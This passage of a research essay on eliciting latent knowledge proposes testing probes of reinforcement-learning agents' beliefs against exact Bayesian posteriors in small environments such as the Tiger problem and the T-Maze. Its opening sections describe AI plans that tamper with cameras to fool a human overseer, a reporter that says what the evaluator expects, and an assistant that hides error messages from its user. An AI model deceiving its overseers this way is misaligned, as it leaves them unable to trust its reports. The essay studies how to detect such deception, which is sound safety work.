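# Probing reinforcement-learning agents for beliefs as a test of methods for eliciting latent knowledge

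## What are beliefs, probes and latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes about facts its developers cannot check. Researchers have proposed many methods, including fitting small models, called probes, to a neural network's internal activations in the hope of reading its beliefs directly. All of these methods are hard to test because nobody has an independent record of a large AI system's beliefs to check the results against.

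Part of that difficulty goes away in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards. If the environment is small and its rules are known, researchers can work out what an ideal reasoner would believe after any sequence of observations and compare that with what a probe reads from the trained agent.

### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name. Its running example is a diamond in the SmartVault, a building with so many sensors and actuators that its owner needs an AI system to operate it. The system has a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage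 looks good to a human.

Some of those sequences stop the thief. Others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. Adding cameras only increases the number of devices that a sequence has to fool. But the predictor must contain information about the tampering in some form, since it correctly predicted what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second output to the network, a "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

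Humans supply the answers that train the reporter, so they label only episodes they can follow, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would get a perfect score on those episodes. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, and so reports what the system believes. The human simulator, as Christiano and colleagues call it, works out what a human would conclude from the footage and reports that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a reporter that simulates whatever person or mechanism judges the answers.

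The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and the data don't favour either one. Labelling mistakes favour the evaluation simulator, because it reproduces them and so gets a lower loss. Otherwise, the reporters' answers differ only when a plan fools the camera in a way no human would notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe.

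Christiano and colleagues point out that labels based on what really happened would favour the direct translator, but they argue that none of the methods they considered for collecting such labels is enough in the worst case. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters and proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, then asking it at deployment for the answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator.

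Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for the predictor to "know" about the tampering. Their informal criteria include that some feature of the system's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking makes the system perform better. Friedl and colleagues give more exact definitions for the agent's report. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be false. Checking honesty therefore requires access to that model, which nobody has for a large system. Behaviour can still provide some evidence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the probabilities a language model states and still choose as the model does. Failing a test is evidence that the language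 model does not hold those probabilities, but passing does not establish that it does.

### A world small enough to compute

The standard description of an environment with hidden parts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- a set of environment states s, each a full description of the relevant facts at one moment;
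- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a);
- a set of observations o;
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but not the state s. The SmartVault fits this description because its state includes the diamond's location and the camera's condition, while the observation is only the footage.

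Everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode is its history. Given the history and the true rules, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each environment state. These probabilities are the exact posterior. (Many papers call it the "belief state", which invites confusion with whatever the trained agent itself believes.) Nobody has to reread the whole history to compute it. If b is the posterior before action a and observation o, the new posterior b′ is

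b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum moves the old probabilities forward through the possible transitions. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the divisor rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. If the agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal, the posterior for squares one, two and four changes from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east that also does not reveal the goal, the posterior is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it has concentrated on square four even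 though the agent has seen only identical squares.

Their best-known example, the Tiger problem, is simpler. An agent faces two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

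The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so the transition step changes nothing and only the growls matter. Start from even odds and let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. One growl on the left gives

p = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A second growl on the left gives 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel and p returns to 0.5. Only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls matters, because each growl multiplies the odds of its own side by 17/3. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a simple linear memory can reproduce the logarithm of the posterior exactly when states stay fixed or merely swap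 places.

The posterior also determines the best action. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. With one step left, this is higher than the reward of −1 for listening when p is above 0.9.

| Growls so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action with one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
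| One left | 0.85 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Two left | 0.97 | +6.7 | Open right |
| One left, one right | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |

Even in this tiny world, the posterior can favor a state other than the true one. After two growls on the left, the tiger is behind the right-hand door about three times in a hundred. An agent that answers "left" then is wrong, even though it is reporting the best conclusion from its evidence. The agent's own belief is a third quantity, which may match neither the true state nor the posterior.

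### Why the posterior is enough, and why an agent may not compute it

A statistic is any function of the history, and a sufficient statistic is one that keeps everything relevant to a stated purpose. The exact posterior is sufficient for acting optimally. Suppose two different histories lead to the same posterior. The expected reward of any action is an average of R(s, a) weighted by the posterior, so it is the same after both histories, as is the probability of each next observation. The update uses only the old posterior, the action and the observation, so the posteriors stay equal as long as the same actions and observations follow both histories. The same plan is therefore best after either one. In the Tiger problem, "left" and "left, right, left" both give 0.85, so an agent can act optimally without remembering which occurred.

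Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, express this through the Q-function, which gives the highest expected sum of future rewards (later ones usually discounted) that an agent can collect after a given history and next action. The Q-function depends on the history only through the posterior. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a blog post, adds that the posterior is also minimal for knowing the environment state, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that bears on the present state and drops the rest.

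An agent that acts well does not necessarily compute the posterior. The posterior is sufficient, meaning that an agent that has it needs nothing more, but the complete history is sufficient too. An agent could therefore act on stored observations without ever turning them into probabilities.

The agent could also act optimally while storing much less. Kaelbling and colleagues solved a version of the Tiger problem that never ends and discounts later rewards, and they compressed the optimal policy into a small graph. A controller that follows the graph listens until the growls on one side outnumber those on the other by two, then opens the opposite door. It stores only its current position in the graph. The planning algorithm needed posteriors to find the graph, but the running controller contains no probabilities. An observer can translate "two ahead on the left" into a 0.97 probability that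 the tiger is on the left, but only by knowing that growls are 85% reliable, which the controller doesn't store. If growls were only 65% reliable, the same count would mean a probability of 0.78, and the optimal margin would be five.

Trained networks can take similar shortcuts. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) trained networks to predict reward in simulated versions of tasks that neuroscientists had given to mice. An odour signals that a reward will arrive between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later, but in one version no reward comes on a tenth of trials. The paper models the task with 25 environment states, so the exact posterior is a list of 25 probabilities. Networks with only two internal units learned to predict reward accurately, but their activity matched the posterior much less closely than the activity of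 larger networks did. Predicting one reward signal takes less information than tracking every state. Hennig and colleagues note that the full posterior would be useful to an agent that had to pursue many different goals in the same environment, but most experimental agents have only one goal.

### Training an agent and probing its memory

The agents in these experiments are usually recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a vector of numbers from each step to the next. That vector is the memory state. (Papers call it the "hidden state", though it has nothing to do with the hidden part of the environment.) If hₜ is the memory state at step t, the network computes

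hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

from the previous memory state, the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues set this beside the Bayes update, which computes the new posterior from the old posterior, the last action and the new observation. The two have the same form, so a network could in principle learn the Bayes update as its own u. Nothing in the training asks for it.

The network is trained to predict reward accurately. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, a further layer turns the memory state into one number per action, the network's estimate of the Q-function. The agent takes an action and receives a reward r. The error is the difference between the network's estimate for that action and the sum of r and its discounted estimate for the best next action. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, tracing the influence of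 each weight back through the earlier steps of the episode. Suppose a network in the Tiger problem has received two growls on the left and estimates that opening the right-hand door is worth 2. If we ignore rewards from later rounds, the estimate rises a little on most occasions, when the reward is 10, and drops sharply about three times in a hundred, when the reward is −100. Over many episodes it should settle near 6.7. The procedure never uses the exact posterior, and the network never receives the rules of the environment.

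Since the problem restarts after a door opens, the full Q-value of opening the right-hand door is 110p − 100 plus a constant. A network that estimates this value correctly after every history therefore outputs a shifted and rescaled p. That makes the plain Tiger problem a rather weak test of whether reward training produces beliefs over and above reward estimates. The odour task is a better test because its posterior consists of 25 numbers, while the reward prediction is only one.

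To find out what the memory state contains, researchers fit a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers run the trained agent through many episodes with its weights frozen, and at every step they record the memory state hₜ and the quantity of interest, here the exact posterior bₜ. They then find the matrix W that minimizes the total squared difference between Whₜ and bₜ. If the quantity is a yes-or-no fact, they use logistic regression instead.

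A probe with enough weights can match the data it was fitted to by chance, so it must be tested on other data. Hennig and colleagues ran each network through two sessions of 1,000 trials, fitted the probe on the first and scored it on the second. They also added a little noise to the activations to discourage overfitting. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in the posterior that the probe accounts for. Networks with 50 units averaged 0.61 when every trial brought a reward and 0.67 when some trials did not. Before training, with random weights, the same networks scored 0.38 and 0.41, more than half of what they scored after training.

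When a probe predicts a quantity well on held-out data, the quantity is decodable from the activations. This means that someone outside the network can extract the information, but the network itself may not use it.

Linear probes are a reasonable place to start because the probability of each next observation in a POMDP is a linear function of the posterior, as *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) explains. In the Tiger problem, the chance that the next growl comes from the left is 0.15 + 0.7p, where p is the posterior probability that the tiger is on the left. If a network stores the posterior, or a linear transformation of it, a linear probe can recover such predictions. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network does so.

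Researchers also apply probes to language models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the hope of finding activation patterns that correspond to the truth, even on questions that human evaluators cannot verify. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. On a role-playing test set, the probe scored 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of deceptive from honest answers. But the score measures agreement with labels from the people who built the test set. Those labels did not record what the model believed, and the people who built the test set could not have labeled questions they couldn't answer themselves.

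### The proposal

In a small POMDP with known rules, an experimenter can train an agent on reward alone and compute the exact posterior after each history the agent encounters. The experimenter then applies a belief-reading method to the agent's activations or answers and scores the readings against the posterior. The experimenter can also add an evaluator who sees less than the agent does, which recreates the diamond owner's problem in a setting where the experimenter knows the right answer. The aim is to test methods this way before anyone relies on them for systems whose beliefs nobody can compute.

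Christiano and colleagues argue for taking simple cases seriously. They analyse a predictor that reasons by explicit probabilistic inference, and concede that real systems will be messier, but remark that it would be strange for a reporter to work on the messy systems and fail on the tidy one. If they are right, failure in a small POMDP is strong evidence against a method. Success is weaker evidence in its favour, because a large model may store what it knows in quite different ways, and because the exact posterior is what the agent should believe, which may differ from what an imperfectly trained agent does believe.

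## What does a known posterior add to a record of the true state?

The program that runs a simulated environment stores the environment's state at every step, so an experimenter can label each of the agent's memory states with the true environment state and train a probe on those labels without computing a posterior. This takes little compute and works in environments of any size. But the true state is only one of four quantities that these tests involve, and a probe that predicts it well may still be wrong about what the agent believes.

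### Four answers to one question

Suppose the tiger is behind the left-hand door, and the agent listens three times and hears growls from the left, the right and the right again. An evaluator hears only the first growl. The agent retains only the last two, which it combines correctly. How probable is it that the tiger is on the left?

| Quantity | What it depends on | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
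| True environment state | The facts | 1 |
| Exact posterior | The agent's complete history and the true rules | 0.15 |
| Agent's belief | What the agent has retained and how it uses it | 0.03 |
| Evaluator's posterior | The first growl and the true rules | 0.85 |

On this episode, the evaluator's posterior is closest to the truth by luck. Scoring probes against the true state would rank a probe that reads the evaluator's posterior first and a probe that correctly reads the agent's belief last. Over many episodes the luck averages out and the exact posterior scores best, but a probe that accurately reads this forgetful agent's belief still scores lower.

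Friedl and colleagues distinguish two reasons an evaluator can know less than an agent. The agent may observe more, as it does here, or both may receive the same data but only the agent can interpret it, as when a drone streams laser measurements that its operator cannot read. In the drone's case, the evaluator's posterior equals the agent's exact posterior because both have the same evidence, but the evaluator's actual belief falls short of it.

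To compute the evaluator's posterior, an experimenter must also specify how the evaluator expects the agent to behave. The agent's posterior doesn't need this assumption, because the agent knows its own actions and can condition on them. An evaluator who doesn't see those actions has to average over what the agent might have done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from its user. A user who sees no error has to judge whether the assistant did nothing or failed and hid the error, and the odds depend on how such assistants tend to behave.

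### The best possible score

After one growl, a probe that always predicts the side of the growl is right 85% of the time. No probe can do better, because nothing in the history distinguishes the other 15% of episodes. Zhao and colleagues use the same rule, predicting the most probable state under the exact posterior, as the benchmark for their linear memories because no rule has a lower error rate.

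Log loss has a similar limit. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true state, averaged over episodes. With logarithms to base 2, an output of 0.85 gives a loss of 0.23 bits when the growl came from the right place and 2.74 bits when it did not. The average over episodes is 0.61 bits, the lowest any probe can achieve.

Without these limits it is hard to tell a good score from a bad one. Hennig and colleagues knew the limit in their odour task because they could score the exact posterior itself as a predictor of the true state. They could therefore report that probes of their trained networks came close to the best possible result. *SkyNet* (2026) had no such limit for comparison when it probed card-playing agents for hidden quantities such as the total value of the face-down cards. Only one of the three sets of activations it tested gave a positive R²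 on both hidden-card totals. The positive values were modest, but the limit may have been modest too. In the Tiger problem after one growl, even a perfect probe accounts for only 49% of the variance in the tiger's true position. The negative scores are easier to interpret. Probes of the baseline agent scored −1.062 on the true difference in score between the players, where always guessing the average would give about zero, so those probes failed whatever the limit was.

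The posterior also removes noise from the labels. After a growl on the left, 15% of the true-state labels are "right". Estimating the 0.85 probability of "left" from such labels with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,275 episodes with the same history, and a long history may never repeat. Bayes' rule gives the probability immediately. The posterior can also reveal overconfidence in a single probe output. If a probe outputs 0.99 for "left" after one growl on the left and the tiger is there, it scores better against the true-state label than if it had output the correct 0.85, but comparison with the posterior shows that it is 0.14 too high.

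### What a probe trained on the truth converges to

Moreno, Humplik and colleagues, in *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, trained models to predict the environment state from an agent's memory state. Suppose such a probe outputs probabilities q(s) for the memory state hₜ. Its expected log loss there is

−Σₛ p(s | hₜ) log q(s)

which is smallest when q(s) = p(s | hₜ). Given enough data and a flexible enough form, the probe therefore converges to the probability of each environment state given the memory state. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the corresponding result for networks that learn to predict labels from context, and note that it describes the best function without establishing that any particular network can learn it.

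However, the exact posterior conditions on the history, and several histories may lead to the same memory state hₜ. If they do, p(s | hₜ) is the average of their posteriors, weighted by how often each history occurs. This average equals the exact posterior only if all those histories have the same posterior, which means that the memory state keeps all the information in the history about the environment state.

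Suppose an agent has listened twice but remembers only the latest growl, which came from the left. The history was either "left, left", with a posterior of 0.97, or "right, left", with a posterior of 0.5. The first history accounts for 74.5% of such cases, so the probe converges to 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5, or 0.85. This output is well calibrated, because the tiger is on the left 85% of the time when the probe gives 0.85. The probe's accuracy is also 85%. A perfect probe of an agent that remembers both growls has the same accuracy, since it is right 97% of the time when the growls agree and half the time when they don't. Calibration and accuracy therefore don't show that the first agent has forgotten a growl. Log loss is 0.61 bits for the first agent's probe and 0.40 bits for the second's, but someone would need to know that 0.40 was attainable to detect the missing growl from the first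 figure.

Training the probe on exact posteriors instead would not recover the missing growl, because the best prediction of the posterior from hₜ is the same average, p(s | hₜ). With posterior labels, though, the probe needs less data to learn that average, and the experimenter can measure how far its output is from the exact posterior.

### Scoring a decoded belief

Three scores are in common use. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a reading q from the exact posterior b is

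Σₛ b(s) log(b(s) ÷ q(s))

which is the amount by which the reading's expected log loss exceeds the minimum. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The third is R², the share of variation explained. The table applies them to four probes after a single growl.

| Probability given to the side of the growl | Accuracy | KL divergence (bits) | Brier score | R² against the posterior |
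|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (exact) | 85% | 0 | 0.128 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 85% | 0.08 | 0.147 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 0.40 | 0.147 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.250 | 0 |

Accuracy measures only whether the probe picks the right side. The Brier score and R² treat overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so the probe that outputs 0.99 scores fairly well on both. By KL divergence, it is slightly worse than a probe that always outputs 50%. The KL penalty for false confidence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if a reading gives zero probability to a state that the posterior allows. KL divergence is therefore the natural choice when a confident mistake would be especially harmful, but a few extreme readings can dominate the average. R² also depends on how much the posterior varies in the test data, so the same errors produce a lower score in an environment where the posterior seldom changes.

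A probe's score also depends on the target it is compared with. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. A linear probe for the exact posterior over the next hidden state reached about 91% accuracy, with a squared error of 0.011. Because the target was the posterior itself, a perfect probe would score 100%, so the missing 9% is real error. A probe on the same activations reached only about 60% when its target was the state that a standard algorithm picked as most likely given the whole sequence. Using only that label would have greatly understated how much information the networks encoded about the hidden state.

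Agarwal and colleagues mainly compare entropies to check whether the network's prediction is as uncertain as it should be. In the Tiger problem, this comparison can miss a serious error. A probability of 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door has the same entropy as a probability of 0.85 that it is behind the right, so a reading that swapped the doors would pass. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that equal entropies don't guarantee equal distributions, and they also compare the full distributions using KL divergence.

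### When the reading and the posterior disagree

A trained agent's belief may differ from the exact posterior because its memory is too small, its training was incomplete, or the test differs from its training. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of the third cause. They trained a transformer on sequences with 20 predictions each, and its average entropy error at that length was 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50, the error was 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times as large. The network outputs its probabilities directly, so the error certainly comes from the network and not from a probe.

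The design of a network can also produce beliefs that differ from the posterior. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers whose final activations closely matched the exact posterior, but whose activations halfway through the network followed another pattern. The attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each past observation, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies. In its basic form, this additive rule would turn two growls on the left into 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.2, which is too large to be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the pattern from theory, which is good evidence that the mismatch comes from the network and that a better probe wouldn't remove it.

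An agent trained on reward outputs only actions or reward estimates, so the experimenter has to estimate its belief with a probe. If the probe gives 0.70 after one growl, the agent may believe 0.70, or it may believe 0.85 and the probe may be too simple, or trained on too little data, to recover it. Zhang and colleagues ran into the second problem when they decoded finer properties of a posterior, where a linear probe left discrepancies that a probe with one extra layer reduced. But a more flexible probe can also do the inference itself, so a better fit does not show what the agent had computed.

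A probe can also hide the agent's mistakes. If an agent treats growls as 95% reliable, its belief after one growl is 0.95. A probe trained on exact posteriors learns to map the resulting memory state to 0.85, because that is its label, so it gets a perfect score without revealing the agent's overconfidence.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell the agent's errors from the probe's:

- **Alternative posteriors.** An experimenter can compute what an agent with a specific limitation should believe. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) defines an approximate posterior that uses only the last L steps of the history. If readings match the two-step version better than the exact one, a short memory is a plausible explanation. The same approach works for changed rules, with a posterior computed from the rules the agent trained on. A close match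 is still only a match, and a poor probe that relies on recent observations could produce it too.
- **Near-optimal return.** An agent that collects almost as much reward as possible has presumably not lost much that its task requires, which shifts suspicion to the probe. But Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found agents that did nearly as well as possible in several small tasks, including easier versions of the Tiger problem, although their internal representations were not equivalent to the posterior. Poor return is ambiguous as well. In another task, one of eleven levers reveals which of the others pays most. Agents trained only on reward learned to pull it first and then failed to use the answer consistently, which could be a failure to remember it or a failure to act on it.
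- **Larger networks.** If the mismatch shrinks as the network grows, as in the odour task of Hennig and colleagues, limited capacity was probably part of the cause. However, a larger network also gives the probe more activations to work with, and in that task the match improved with size in untrained networks too. Only an improvement beyond that of the untrained networks points to something the agent learned.
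- **Errors in action.** With one step left in the Tiger problem, opening a door is worthwhile only above 0.9. The agent that believes 0.95 after one growl opens the door, and its mistake contradicts the probe's reading of 0.85. If a probe instead gave 0.95 in the cases where the agent opens too early and 0.85 where it listens, the agreement would support the readings. An action reveals only which side of a threshold the belief is on, though, and beliefs are not the only possible cause. An agent that correctly believes 0.85 but expects the tiger to cost 60 instead of 100 would also open, since 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 60 is −0.5, better than the −1 for listening.

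The last of these is the most informative because only it compares the reading with behavior that results from the agent's beliefs. Researchers can strengthen it by varying the rewards, which moves the threshold and so narrows down what the agent believes.

Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a Tiger problem in which the tiger moves and growls are 70% reliable, then tested them with growls that were 80% reliable. The agent trained only on reward averaged −25.6, while one that had also learned to predict its observations averaged −15.9, which was close to optimal. Starting from even odds, one growl should now raise the probability that the tiger is behind the indicated door to 0.80, but an agent that kept its old rules would put it at 0.70. Refitting a probe on the new posteriors would correct this error in the probe's output and hide it, so a probe fitted before the change and not refitted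 is more likely to reveal it.

### From exact answers to bare labels

All of this depends on having the exact posterior, which soon takes too much computation. One update combines every old state with every new one, so it takes up to n² multiplications for n states. That is manageable for the 25 states of the odour task, but thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion states. In a continuous environment, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Careful task design can postpone the problem. Kuo and colleagues built a task in which a cart moves along a continuous track towards a hidden goal, but the goal can be in only two places, so the posterior over it is a single number.

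A posterior that can be computed isn't always useful. In the deterministic maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, the history always identifies the exact state, so the posterior gives that state a probability of 1 and adds nothing to a true-state label.

When enumeration fails, the usual substitute is a particle filter, which Lambrechts and colleagues used for their continuous environments. It represents the posterior by a collection of sampled states, called particles. At each step it moves every particle at random according to the transition rules, weights it by how likely it makes the new observation, and resamples the particles in proportion to their weights. The fraction of particles in a region then approximates the region's probability. With 1,000 independent particles, the standard error on a probability of 0.85 is about 0.01, which is small enough for many comparisons. But a state with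 a probability of one in 10,000 will have no particle about 90% of the time. The filter then gives it a probability of zero, and a probe that correctly gives it a slightly higher one looks wrong. Using more particles reduces these errors, and an experimenter can check whether doubling the number changes a result.

A particle filter still requires the environment's rules in a usable form. Without them, or where the state is too large even for sampling, only the true-state labels are left. Moreno and colleagues used only such labels in a version of Pac-Man where the agent sees a 5 × 5 window of a 15 × 19 maze and must track ghosts outside it. They trained models to predict the whole maze from the memory of different agents, and the predictions were best for an agent that had learned to predict the true state during its own training. This comparison ranks the agents by how much their memories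 retain, but it does not show how close any of them comes to the best possible prediction.

Without a known posterior, experimenters can still get an upper bound on the lowest possible log loss by training a separate network to predict the state from complete histories. A probe with a higher loss than this network has room to improve. A probe that matches the network may still be far from the lowest possible loss, because both may have missed the same evidence.

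## What do probes find in agents trained only for reward?

The memory states of agents trained only for reward usually contain a good deal of information about the exact posterior. How much they contain depends on the network and on which information helps the agent earn reward, which may differ from what an outsider wants to know.

### A maze, a mountain and five kinds of network

Lambrechts and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents in versions of two environments. At intervals during training, they measured how much the agents' memory state revealed about the posterior.

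The T-Maze is a corridor that ends in a junction, with a treasure either up or down from there. The agent learns which from its first observation. After that, every square looks the same until the junction. The agent gets a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall or taking the wrong turn. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.98. The corridor was 50 or 100 steps long, and in a stochastic 50-step version, 30% of moves went in a random direction.

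In the Mountain Hike, the agent walks towards a summit and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so it should climb quickly and keep to the ridges. In a harder version, the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts facing north, south, east or west but doesn't observe which, so it has to work out its orientation from how the altitude changes as it moves.

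Lambrechts and colleagues tested five types of recurrent network, which differ in how they keep and overwrite information in memory. The LSTM and GRU are standard, the MGU is a simpler variant, and the BRC and nBRC are designed for long-lasting memory. The researchers trained each type four times in each environment.

Instead of a linear probe, they used mutual information, which is the number of bits that the memory state h reveals about the posterior b:

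I(h; b) = Σ p(h, b) log₂ [p(h, b) ÷ (p(h) p(b))]

It is zero if the two are unrelated, and it cannot exceed the entropy of b. Memory states are vectors of continuous numbers, so nobody can fill in these probabilities by counting. Lambrechts and colleagues trained another neural network to estimate the sum. This network receives a memory state and a posterior and gives the pair a score f. Some pairs come from the same moment of an episode, and others are shuffled. The quantity

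(average of f over real pairs) − log (average of eᶠ over shuffled pairs)

is never higher than the true mutual information, apart from sampling error, so training the network to maximize it gives a lower bound. The method can pick up any relationship between memory and posterior, however tangled. A high value therefore doesn't mean that a linear probe would find the same information.

In all five settings, the networks' information about the posterior and their return (the total discounted reward per episode) rose together during training. Networks that learned a task badly, such as the LSTM in the T-Maze, also held less of this information.

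| Environment | Correlation of information with return | Rank correlation | Correlation within each network type |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Stochastic T-Maze | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.80 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.43 to 0.74 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 to 0.67 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they pool measurements from throughout training and across network types. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the correlation within four of the five network types is only 0.30 to 0.45, so some of the pooled 0.60 reflects differences between good and bad architectures.

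### Where the bits are

The best agents in the 50-step T-Maze reached about 6.5 bits. The maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, because the maze has 102 non-terminal states and an optimal agent visits them equally often. These agents therefore encode almost all of the posterior, though they hardly need most of that information.

The 102 states are 51 positions times two possible places for the treasure. Position accounts for log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, and the treasure's place for one bit. An agent needs only 1.14 of these 6.67 bits to act well, enough to know which side the treasure is on and whether it has reached the junction. It can then walk right until it sees the junction and turn the way its first observation indicated.

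| What the memory state holds | Information about the posterior | How often the agent finds the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 5.67 bits | Half the time |
| Treasure side, and whether this is the junction | 1.14 bits | Always |
| Position and treasure side | 6.67 bits | Always |

An agent could forget where the treasure is and still hold 85% of the available information. A person questioning the agent would surely ask about the treasure, and the total number of bits is a poor measure of whether the agent could answer.

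Lambrechts and colleagues observe that no agent with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, and they conclude that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information. The maze itself requires far less than 5 bits, as the second row of the table shows. The more likely explanation is the training method, because discounting makes the values that Q-learning estimates depend on position. With k steps left to the junction, the best action is worth 4 × 0.98ᵏ, which is 1.46 at the start of the corridor, 2.41 halfway along and 3.92 one step before the junction. The squares in between look identical, so the network can get these values right only by counting its steps. A network that gave the same estimate everywhere would typically be off by about 0.7.

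The treasure's side, however, does not affect the values anywhere in the corridor, because the two layouts are mirror images. It matters at the junction, where one turn is worth 4 and the other −0.1. So for 50 steps the network can reduce its training error by counting, and remembering the side directly reduces the error only at the last step. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating the Q-function generally takes a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does. An agent trained by a method that adjusts its choices directly, without estimating values, might do just as well with far fewer bits. They did not test such agents, though they expected similar results.

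The best agents must have remembered the treasure's side, because position can account for at most 5.67 of the 6.5 bits, and at least 0.83 bits must therefore concern the side. The evidence from the 100-step maze is weaker. The best agents there reached about 7.0 of 7.66 bits, and position could account for 6.66, which leaves only about 0.34 bits that must concern the side. But these agents found the treasure, so they must have known its side when they reached the junction. Most of the missing 0.66 bits probably comes from the agents losing track of their position or from the estimator falling below the true value.

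Both of these mazes are deterministic, so neither tests whether an agent represents uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues built simple linear memories that provably track a changing state when the transitions are nearly deterministic, so tracking position in such a maze does not require a full Bayesian update. The stochastic maze adds uncertainty only about position, since the first observation still reveals where the treasure is. The Varying Mountain Hike is the most informative of the five settings because the agent is unsure of its orientation, and a wrong guess sends it in the wrong direction. Return rose sharply as information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

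Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether GRU agents still encode information about the posterior in situations their own policies would avoid. They replaced some or all of the agents' actions with random ones. The amount of information still increased over training, even when every action was random, but it was lower when more of the actions were random. These agents had taken exploratory actions a fifth of the time during training, which probably helped. An agent that rarely explores during training may encode much less information about situations its policy avoids.

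### Networks that hold more than they need

Lambrechts and colleagues studied agents that had to estimate a value for every action. Hennig and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which the network takes no actions and predicts only discounted future reward.

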